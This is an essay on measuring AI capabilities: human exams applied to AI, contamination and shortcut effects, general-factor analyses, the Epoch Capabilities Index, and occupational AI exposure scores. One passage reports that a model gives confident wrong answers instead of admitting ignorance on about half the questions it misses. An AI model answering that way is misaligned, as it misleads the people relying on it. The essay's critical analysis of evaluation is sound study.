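Most of these studies tested models from 2025 or early 2026, so today's leading models may well do better. The South Korean result is odd by human standards, because we would expect a medical specialist to beat a generalist on a medical exam. The explanation is probably that the specialised models are much smaller.

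### The same score from different answers

Suppose an exam has ten questions. Five test recall, such as the deadline for filing an appeal, and five test judgment, such as which fact in a client's story matters most. A person and an AI both get seven right. The last column of the table shows how often each would succeed at a job that is one-fifth recall and four-fifths judgment, if they did as well at each kind of task as they did on the exam.

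| | Recall (of 5) | Judgment (of 5) | Total | Expected success in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 4 | 7 | 76% |
| AI | 5 | 2 | 7 | 52% |

An employer who had only ever hired people could know from experience that people who score seven do well in this job. The employer would be right about people but would overestimate the AI. In a job that was four-fifths recall, the employer would underestimate the AI, which would succeed 88% of the time, compared with 64% for the person.

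The exam in this example lacks measurement invariance, which is the condition that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups. The formal definition is

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the distribution of scores. Once you know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to should not change what score you expect. Examiners can check this question by question. They take people and AIs with the same total and compare how often each group gets a given question right. If 60% of the people with seven points know the appeal deadline, and so do all the AIs with seven points, then that question doesn't work in the same way for both.

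Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, ran a check of this kind on a personality questionnaire. They used the model

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

where *α* is a constant, *ε* is noise and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly an answer follows the trait. People rate how well the description "inventive, finds clever ways to do things" fits them, and their answers should reflect how open-minded they are. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, which explains about 6%.

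That is a clear failure of invariance, but it is weak evidence about exams. The model dates from 2023, the test has no right answers, and the comparison treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the questionnaire's items because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time. For licensing exams, the gap between multiple-choice and written results in India is at least a hint of the same problem, though the two kinds of question came from different exams.

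### Are the same questions hard for both?

Exam boards rarely ask easy questions, because a candidate who can answer hard ones can nearly always answer easy ones. If this is not true of an AI, a good score on hard questions doesn't mean it can answer easy ones.

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the questions people find hard are also hard for AI models, using models that are now several generations old. Human difficulty carried over to some extent, since the models did better on questions that people found easier. But the models were unreliable even on the easiest questions, and people who checked the answers often missed the mistakes.

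Some things that hardly matter to a person can make a question hard for AI. Sühr and colleagues cite work by McCoy and colleagues, who found that language models do better when the right answer is a common string of text. Models also seem to do better on subjects that more has been written about. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), an open model with 31 billion parameters initially scored only 52% on the US exam for nuclear reactor operators. The study attributes this partly to training data, since the web has a lot of text about law and medicine, while reactor knowledge is scattered across regulatory and vendor documents. The model's size probably matters too, because the famous medical and legal results came from much larger systems.

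More recent evidence comes mainly from timed tasks. How long a task takes people predicts AI success well in software, but poorly for strong models on hard science questions. So the human order of difficulty is a reasonable first guess for AI only in some fields.

### Leaked questions, shortcuts and wording

The French pupil who saw the words in advance has a close counterpart in AI. Contamination means that test questions, or something very like them, were in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would get a share *p* of the rest right, then

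score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

Memorising a fifth of the questions raises a weak model's score from 50% to 60%, which is enough to pass the medical exam, but raises a strong model's score only from 90% to 92%. Contamination therefore inflates the scores of weak models most, and makes the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

The usual test for contamination is to write fresh questions of the same kind and see whether scores drop. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly on new questions modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. They also warn that developers can spoil a benchmark without any leak, by repeatedly choosing training methods that raise its score until those methods suit the test more than the ability it is meant to measure. Keeping some questions secret helps with leaks, but it can't prevent this kind of tuning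 if developers see the scores.

A model can also find a shortcut unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's body language. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for shortcuts in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained very simple programs to predict the right answer from features such as the words and word pairs in the question. These programs can't reason about law or cause and effect, but they did much better than guessing on several of the benchmarks.

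Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared language models' scores on the questions the simple programs got right with their scores on the questions the programs got wrong. Many models did better on the first group, as one would expect if they were using the same cues as the programs, but there were enough exceptions that the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. A model might also do better on those questions for another reason, such as clearer phrasing.

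Recall can stand in for reasoning in much the same way. A candidate who has seen a thousand worked examples may recognise a new problem and answer it without working anything out. Law students do this, and examiners accept it because nobody can memorise more than a small part of the law. A model can memorise far more, so the same exam may test its reasoning much less.

A model's score can also depend on how the questions are worded. Examiners almost never ask a person the same question in several phrasings, because they assume that someone who knows the answer will recognise the question. But Bean and colleagues point out that language models are sensitive to minor changes in wording, and Sühr and colleagues cite a study in which reordering the answer options lowered accuracy. A single score may therefore be too high or too low because of the phrasing. About a fifth of the benchmarks that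 Bean and colleagues reviewed also demand a particular output format, and a model that knows the answer can lose marks by failing to follow it.

### Should AI sit human exams at all?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. They argue that a test is calibrated on a particular population, and that its scores lose their meaning outside that population until someone shows otherwise.

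They add that the usual evidence for human-like traits would appear even if the traits were missing. On the personality questionnaire, people's average scores are close to the middle of the scale. Many questions come in opposite pairs, so a program that always gives the same answer also scores near the middle and looks human. Researchers often defend a new ability test by showing that models that do well on it also do well on older ones. That might only show that large models with a lot of training data do better on all of these tests.

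I find this convincing as an argument against saying that a model has a certain IQ or personality, but less convincing against exams. "This model answered 90% of the licensing questions correctly" is true whether or not the model has anything like a doctor's understanding, and it is useful to know. Sühr and colleagues also mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. Their case shows the harm in trusting AI too much, but it doesn't show that exam results led them to trust it.

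Their alternative, a test made for AI, is also a long way off. It would need to be calibrated on a population of AIs, and they admit that nobody has settled what that population is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many of these are variants of a few originals. It isn't clear whether a model should count as one test-taker or many, and any calibration could be out of date within months.

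Tests made for AI would also have the other problems in this section. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed were mostly not human exams, and they still had many faults. Among those that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 16% of all the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. These percentages are somewhat imprecise because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Bean and colleagues recommend improvements such as new questions, checks for leaks and an analysis of errors, but they don't ask for a ban on human material.

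Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for starting from human psychology when testing AI capabilities. People who hear that a model "reasons well" will assume what they would assume about a person, such as a decent memory and an ability to handle legal arguments. If researchers use the word, they should test whether those expectations hold. Psychologists have already studied in detail how human abilities relate to one another, and their findings can supply the predictions. If a model departs from those predictions, perhaps with excellent reasoning and a poor working memory, researchers learn either that a test is bad or that "reasoning" needs a different meaning for AI. Freiesleben treats the human pattern as a good starting point and does not assume that it fits AI, which the next section examines.

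There are also practical reasons to keep using human exams. A pass mark is a standard that a profession has debated and the public roughly understands, whereas few people could interpret a score on a new test. Failure is also informative, because a model that can't pass the reactor operators' exam probably shouldn't advise reactor operators, even though passing wouldn't qualify it to. And human exams have some record of predicting how people perform at work, so researchers can test whether they also predict how AI performs.

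To find out, researchers would compare models' exam scores with how well the same models do a job, as Schmidt and Hunter did with employees. This would be hard with the exams we have. When all 14 models in a study pass, and the best are near full marks, their scores differ too little to predict much. The same narrowing of range caused Sackett and colleagues a lot of trouble, and here nobody has a pool of weaker applicants to correct for it. Including older models could widen the range, but then almost any test would seem to predict job performance, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

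## Whether AI abilities go together as human abilities do

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The general factor summarises this pattern, and an employer can use it to make a reasonable guess about abilities that nobody tested. AI test scores will show much the same pattern if newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Researchers have run the same statistics on AI models and usually find an even stronger factor. But a forecaster can use that factor to guess at untested AI abilities only if its cause is similar to that of the human one.

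### Extracting a factor from a table

Suppose four AI systems take three tests. The scores are invented, and the last column comes from the calculation below.

| System | Maths | Coding | Law | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −1.82 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −1.28 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | 1.28 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | 1.82 |

Subtracting each test's average (50) from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation (22.4), a measure of spread, puts the tests on the same scale. System A's 20 in maths becomes −1.34. Maths correlates at 0.8 with both coding and law, and coding correlates at 0.6 with law.

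The last step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the systems out the most. This sum is called the first principal component. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger spread. The best weights are 0.61 for maths and 0.56 for each of the others. The component's variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 2.47. Each adjusted test has a variance of 1, which makes 3 in total, so the component accounts for 82% of the variation in the table.

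The second component is proportional to the coding score minus the law score and accounts for another 13%. It separates B and C, which are relatively good at coding, from A and D.

This method, principal component analysis, is used to explain all the variation in the scores. Factor analysis is similar but treats some of the variation as specific to each test, such as marks lost to a confusing answer format. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, prefers factor analysis for that reason. With either method, researchers usually compare their results with those from a same-sized table of random numbers, because even random numbers produce a first component.

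### One factor or several

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single factor, which, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it seemed to reflect what models had learned more than an ability to solve new kinds of problems. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used components drawn from a model's scores on old tasks to predict how it would do on a new one.

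Most later work has found one large factor, sometimes with smaller ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single factor in data from Hugging Face's public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounted for almost 70%, and two more were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer got 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

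In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer. The comparison is rough because the result depends on which tests are included. The *ADELE technical blog* partly attributes the conflict between findings of three factors and findings of one to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different ones. Still, the studies agree well enough to rule out what *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability.

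### What the factor may be measuring

A researcher who tested schoolchildren of all ages together would find that vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size are correlated, because they all increase with age. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI usually pool older and newer models, which can produce the same kind of correlation.

Suppose systems A and B in the invented table came out in 2023, and C and D in 2025. Across all four systems, coding and law scores correlate at 0.6. But within each year, the system that is better at coding is worse at law. The positive correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two years, so it would be a poor guide to how well a new 2025 system that is good at coding would do at law.

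Kearns measured how much one such difference, model size, matters in real data. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of question from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The correlation between scores on two kinds of question averaged 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what a model's number of parameters could predict. Most of the correlation therefore remains after accounting for size, and training data and release date may explain some of it.

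In Kearns's analysis, the largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the five explained together. Parameter count predicted nearly half of the differences between AI models on that factor. Kearns concluded that the factor was mostly a stand-in for model size and built a statistical model that takes size into account separately. The three largest factors then had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%, so no single factor dominated.

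But Kearns had also rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. With the new scale and no information about size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same result. The rescaling, rather than the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of abilities AI models appear to have can evidently depend on how a researcher scales the scores.

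Another problem is that many of the models are related. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, which is a bit like surveying thousands of people from 64 families. Krakauer points out that different developers' models also train on overlapping text, and that developers all try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without any shared ability.

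Krakauer also separated the models by period. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that specialised reasoning models were splitting up the general factor, but accepts that four models are too few to confirm this. They are also too few to show that there was a general factor in the later period, because random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would give a first component that accounts for about 60% of the variation on average.

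Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent", that could explain why AI scores rise together. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all. Both worlds would produce much the same scores, but a forecaster could expect steady progress on a task that no developer has worked on only in the deep world.

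Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The spread of release dates inflates both figures, so the small drop is weaker evidence for the deep world than it appears. Epoch also found a borderline second component that rose with performance on agentic tasks and fell with performance on vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers this only slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had been trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

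### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can use the correlation between benchmarks without knowing its cause, as long as the correlation lasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses it to combine 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Older benchmarks link the oldest models to intermediate ones, and harder benchmarks link the intermediate models to the newest, so two models can be compared on the index even if they never took the same test.

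Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which treats a whole benchmark like a single question in item response theory:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores alone, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the units.

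The slopes vary a lot. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model has to gain about 35 points to go from scoring 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it has to gain about 13. A forecaster who expects the best model to gain ten points can convert that gain into predicted benchmark scores. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and ARC-AGI's slope, going from 166 to 176 would raise a model's predicted score from 30% to 78%.

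The index can also be used to roughly forecast time horizons. When it launched, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, or 3.2 doublings at that rate. METR's January estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes, so GPT-6 Astra's horizon should be about 33 hours. By November the best models had horizons of about 40 hours, so the rule of thumb has held up well, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

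The general score is less useful for choosing between two leading models. Astra has an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. When Lee breaks the index down by subject, Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but gets 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 gets 167. If Astra scored 50% on a software benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, Fable 5.1 should score about 65%. A software company that picked the model with the higher general score would get the one that is weaker at software engineering.

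Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this software advantage in most generations of Claude, but the gap in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These differences are small next to the 16 points gained since GPT-5, so the index shows how far the leading models have advanced better than it shows what any one of them is good at.

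### Order without distances

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better. A pupil whose French mark rises from 40 to 60 has improved, but that doesn't mean their French is 50% better. A teacher can rank pupils as long as better ones score higher most of the time. Comparing the sizes of two improvements would require each extra mark to represent the same gain in French all the way up the scale.

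Epoch says in its FAQ that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that these distances come from the curve Epoch chose to connect capability with scores, and that other curves might fit about as well.

The choice of curve can change how fast models appear to improve. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, the two improvements are almost equal, at 2.0 and 1.9 log-odds. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, starts from the simpler assumption that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy. On a straight line, the improvements are 38 and 10 percentage points, so progress has slowed sharply. Both methods rank the three models in the same order.

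That example exaggerates the problem by using scores near 100%. For models that score 30%, 50% and 70%, both curves put the middle model halfway between the other two. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, which keeps much of the evidence in the range where the curves agree. Lewis accepts that the choice of curve affects the details more than the broad trend.

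He is more worried that the tests change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks that current models can almost do, and many of the new ones since 2024 have tested mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the same skills developers were training models for. Progress could then seem to speed up partly because the tests had moved toward the models' strengths.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a partial check. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics index, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. It didn't speed up on WeirdML, the only measure based on a single benchmark. Lewis would expect this, but Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers hadn't trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from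 before reasoning models, so a real change of pace would have been easy to miss.

Time horizons are measured in hours, so the differences between them seem meaningful, but Lewis thinks they lead to odd conclusions too. By the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all the progress in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, after more than a dozen since GPT-2. Hardly anyone would defend the comparison in minutes, so even people who like time horizons seem to treat doublings as the real units of progress.

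Lewis's argument is weaker against forecasts of the index itself. Someone who predicts when a model will score 180 only needs the past pattern to continue, and can test the method by hiding recent results and trying to predict them. Epoch compared its trend curves this way, mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. The argument is much stronger against claims that AI improved twice as much this year as last, or assumptions that each additional point on the index will mean the same amount of work automated.

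### The jagged profile

A strong general factor doesn't mean that models are equally good at everything. If the invented table had a fourth test on which all four systems scored 5, that test would drop out of the calculation because its scores don't vary, and the first component would still account for 82% of the variation in the other three. Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show a weakness that they all share. The ECI has the same limit because its difficulties reflect what is hard for AI models on average, not what is hard for people.

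The best models' abilities look very uneven compared with people's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November it released an AI-generated proof of exactly how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers grows with the grids' size, which researchers had been trying to work out for decades.

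We would expect a person who could do this to know when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Of the questions GPT-6 Astra failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 51%. In the same company's test of long office projects, Astra's analysis was better than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its presentation was worse. Hong found with later versions of Astra and Fable that topping the ECI was not enough to meet the standard for an Epoch employee.

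An AI's skill profile sometimes depends on the software used to test it. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. According to EconoTimes (2026), the benchmark's operator recorded that score with an adapter for the provider's system, but only 62.7% with its standard software. The 37-point difference came from a change of software that no human exam would treat as part of the candidate.

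Weak spots can also shrink quickly. The rate of wrong answers, now 51%, was 92% for the previous model. Even the lower ARC-AGI-3 score is twice Claude Opus 5's score in July. Forecasters may err as much by assuming that today's weaknesses will last as by ignoring them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described an early version of this unevenness in the 1980s. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning, in his view, is a recent ability that feels difficult mainly because we aren't very good at it.

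The evolutionary explanation still fits the contrast between proving theorems and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, but it doesn't explain why a model can be so much better at mathematics than at laying out a report, since evolution hardly prepared people for either.

A more recent explanation is that models are trained on verifiable tasks, where a program can automatically reward success. Epoch notes that the three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

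Easy checking can't be the whole explanation either. A program can mark WeirdML, yet progress there showed no sign of speeding up. Software and mathematics are both easy to check, yet Claude models have long been stronger in software. Developers' choices about what to work on also seem to matter, and outsiders will find those harder to predict than which tasks a program can mark.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

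Another approach is to report a model's abilities separately instead of averaging them. The ADeLe scales, introduced in 2025, rate each task on how much it demands of several abilities, and rate each model on the same abilities. Suppose that checking a long contract demands level 3 in legal knowledge and level 4 in keeping track of a long text. A model at level 5 in legal knowledge and level 3 in keeping track will probably miss something, even though its levels add up to more than the task demands. A single index could hide this weakness because the model's extra knowledge would raise its score.

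The ratings describe the tasks, so they should stay the same when new models appear, whereas a model's ECI can shift as Epoch adds results for other models. But the ratings depend on someone choosing the right list of abilities. The obvious source is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben would start from. It has narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and the general factor at the top.

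A profile is worth the extra trouble for forecasting if it predicts results on new tasks better than one number does. Kearns ran a small test of this, using abilities inferred from scores rather than ADeLe's ratings. Kearns left out each of the 19 kinds of question in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of results on the omitted kind to learn how those abilities related to its scores, and predicted the strongest 20%. Forecasters do something similar when they use results from weaker models to predict those of stronger ones.

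Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Principal components, following Ruan and colleagues, reduced it to 1.47, and Kearns's set of separate abilities reduced it to 1.16. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and much of it came from one kind of question, about working out when someone was free. Without those questions, the errors would be 0.99 and 0.89.

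Test scores predicted new results much better than model size did. Dividing the scores into distinct abilities added little to what components already provided, and only the first component seemed to matter much. All 19 kinds of question were short and multiple-choice, the format where a general score should do best. A profile of distinct abilities is more useful when the new task is unlike the old tests, as a whole job would be.

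## Predicting automation from the abilities jobs require of people

To judge whether AI could do a job, a forecaster needs to know what the job involves and what AI can do. O*NET, the database from which Mertens and colleagues drew their text tasks, describes the jobs. It lists the tasks in each American occupation and rates the abilities the occupation requires. Economists use these lists to judge how much of each job AI could do or speed up, then combine the judgments into a single number called the exposure score.

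### Scoring a barber

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. People and GPT-4 separately rated the work of 1,016 occupations. For each task, they judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if ChatGPT alone would be enough, 0.5 if the model would first need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. Tasks that O*NET marks as core to the occupation get double weight.

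Barbers scored fairly high on exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues themselves call curious. An example with invented tasks and ratings shows how this can happen.

| Task | Weight | Could a language model halve the time? | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut hair | 2 | No | 0 |
| Trim beards | 2 | No | 0 |
| Clean the tools and chair | 2 | No | 0 |
| Take payments and record sales | 2 | With extra software | 1 |
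| Order supplies | 1 | With extra software | 0.5 |
| Write appointment reminders | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Read up on new products | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The last column adds up to 3.5 and the weights to 11, so the barber's exposure is 32%. It would be 18% if the two software tasks counted for nothing and 45% if they counted in full. The human raters' averages for all occupations were 30%, 14% and 46% respectively, so the barber's exposure is about average.

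But if the barber spends 90% of the day cutting, trimming and cleaning, halving the time spent on everything else would free only 5% of the day. The score counts tasks rather than hours, and a job can have many tasks that take little time.

By the human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half their tasks exposed to existing models alone. That share would rise to as much as 49% if developers built all the software the raters had in mind.

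### Occupations, abilities or tasks

Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) had classified whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a program to classify 702 occupations from nine O*NET ratings, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

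Frey and Osborne chose those nine ratings because they expected the abilities behind them to be the hardest to automate. A job that required a lot of originality therefore looked safe. Their expectation was reasonable in 2013, but it has proved more accurate for dexterity than for originality.

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, rely on the human profile more heavily. They start with ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and O*NET's 52 human abilities. Survey respondents judged how closely each application relates to each ability. An occupation's exposure is then

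exposure = Σ(*A* · *L* · *I*) / Σ(*L* · *I*)

where the sums run over the 52 abilities, *A* is how closely AI relates to an ability, and *L* and *I* are O*NET's ratings of the ability's prevalence and importance in the occupation.

After ChatGPT came out, Felten and colleagues recalculated the scores using only language modelling instead of all ten AI applications. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones, which suggests that the ranking depends mostly on which jobs require thinking and talking from people. The choice of application does affect the top of the list. Telemarketers rank first for language modelling, while interior designers rank first in an image-generation version that Seamans presented in *Occupational Exposure to AI* (2024).

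Eloundou and colleagues use less of the human profile, taking only the list of tasks and, as a yardstick, the time people need to do them. Their raters judge directly what AI can do, so the scores depend on how well the raters know both AI and the job. The human raters knew language models well but came from few occupations. They agreed with GPT-4 on 81% of tasks about whether ChatGPT alone would be enough. However, each answered no about 85% of the time, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed on about 75% of tasks. Agreement was better for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

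Newer models disagree on the ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Yin and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 apply the 2023 rules. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, so a forecaster could substantially change a headline figure by choosing a different model to do the rating.

### The OECD's tests and scales

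The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, first tried to compare AI with people using its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests adults' literacy and numeracy in many countries. Computer scientists read the questions and judged whether AI could answer each one, but AI didn't take the test. They thought AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions and two-thirds of the numeracy questions, according to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

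They disagreed about numeracy partly because some imagined a separate program for each question, while others imagined one system that could handle them all. This problem doesn't arise when testing people, because the same person answers every question.

In literacy, AI scored about as well as adults who read better than most. The OECD calculated that 59% of workers use literacy every day at or below that level, and concluded that AI could affect those parts of their work. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI could replace those workers.

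The OECD has since developed nine scales of human ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything people can do. The table lists the OECD's latest published ratings, which describe AI in November 2024, and the main systems it cites for each.

| Scale | AI's level | Systems cited |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models, social robots |
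| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and model-checking programs |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and similar systems |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation |

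These ratings are two years old, and the OECD had planned its first update for early 2026. The rating of 2 for problem solving looks badly out of date after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026.

Even in 2024, no single AI system had this profile. The OECD gave the 3 for creativity to AlphaZero and rated language models at 2, and neither can pick up a box. An employer who needs creativity and language in the same job would look for one person with both, but someone would have to combine the AI systems, and the OECD warns that narrow abilities may not combine easily.

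The OECD compares AI with a job by rating both on the same scales. Its example is a teacher adapting lessons to the needs of different pupils, a task it tentatively rates at level 5 for language, 5 for social interaction and 4 for problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings are two levels lower in language, three in social interaction and two in problem solving.

In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), the OECD applied this method to whole occupations. A smaller gap between AI's levels and a job's requirements means higher exposure. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports an average gap of 0.8 for office and administrative support, followed by 2.0 for production work and 2.5 for food preparation and serving. The average is 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services.

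This ranking conflicts with that of Felten and colleagues, who found legal services to be the industry most exposed to language modelling. They measured how much AI relates to the abilities a job uses, and lawyers use language all day. The ranking here is based on how far AI falls short of the abilities a job requires, which puts lawyers near the bottom because they need to use language very well. Frank and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues summarise, found that exposure scores from the past decade correlated only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively.

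The OECD's ranking of kitchen work seems doubtful. Cooks' and waiters' work looks close to what AI can do because it requires only modest levels on most of the scales. But a robot that works well in a tidy factory may need years of research before it can cope with a crowded kitchen. If one missing level in manipulation counts the same as one missing level in language, the gap between AI's abilities and a job's requirements is a poor guide to which jobs AI will be able to do first.

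### Where the human profile misleads

O*NET, like a law exam, leaves out some abilities that nearly every adult has. Its 52 abilities don't include getting to know an office by working there for a month. A job description wouldn't mention this either, but an employer would struggle to keep someone who started every morning knowing only what was in the files. The OECD's scales do include learning gradually from experience. They put it at level 4 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, one level above the AI of 2024.

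A list of tasks also leaves out how the tasks depend on one another. Suppose a payroll clerk types in everyone's hours, queries the ones that look wrong and sends out the payments. If AI can do the first and last tasks, the clerk's exposure score is two-thirds. But the clerk used to spot odd entries while typing, and now has to read through the hours separately. The score therefore overstates the time saved, and if the clerk skips the reading, some people get the wrong pay.

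Eloundou and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks don't describe most work properly. According to Lund and colleagues, the three newer models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The connections between tasks probably matter a lot in these jobs, though vague descriptions may also explain the differences.

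The third difficulty is that we can't tell from an ability's importance to people whether it is what limits AI. Seamans compares surgeons with slaughterers and meat packers. Both need deft hands, but surgeons also need to reason about problems. Surgeons are at the 52nd percentile of exposure to AI and slaughterers at the 2nd.

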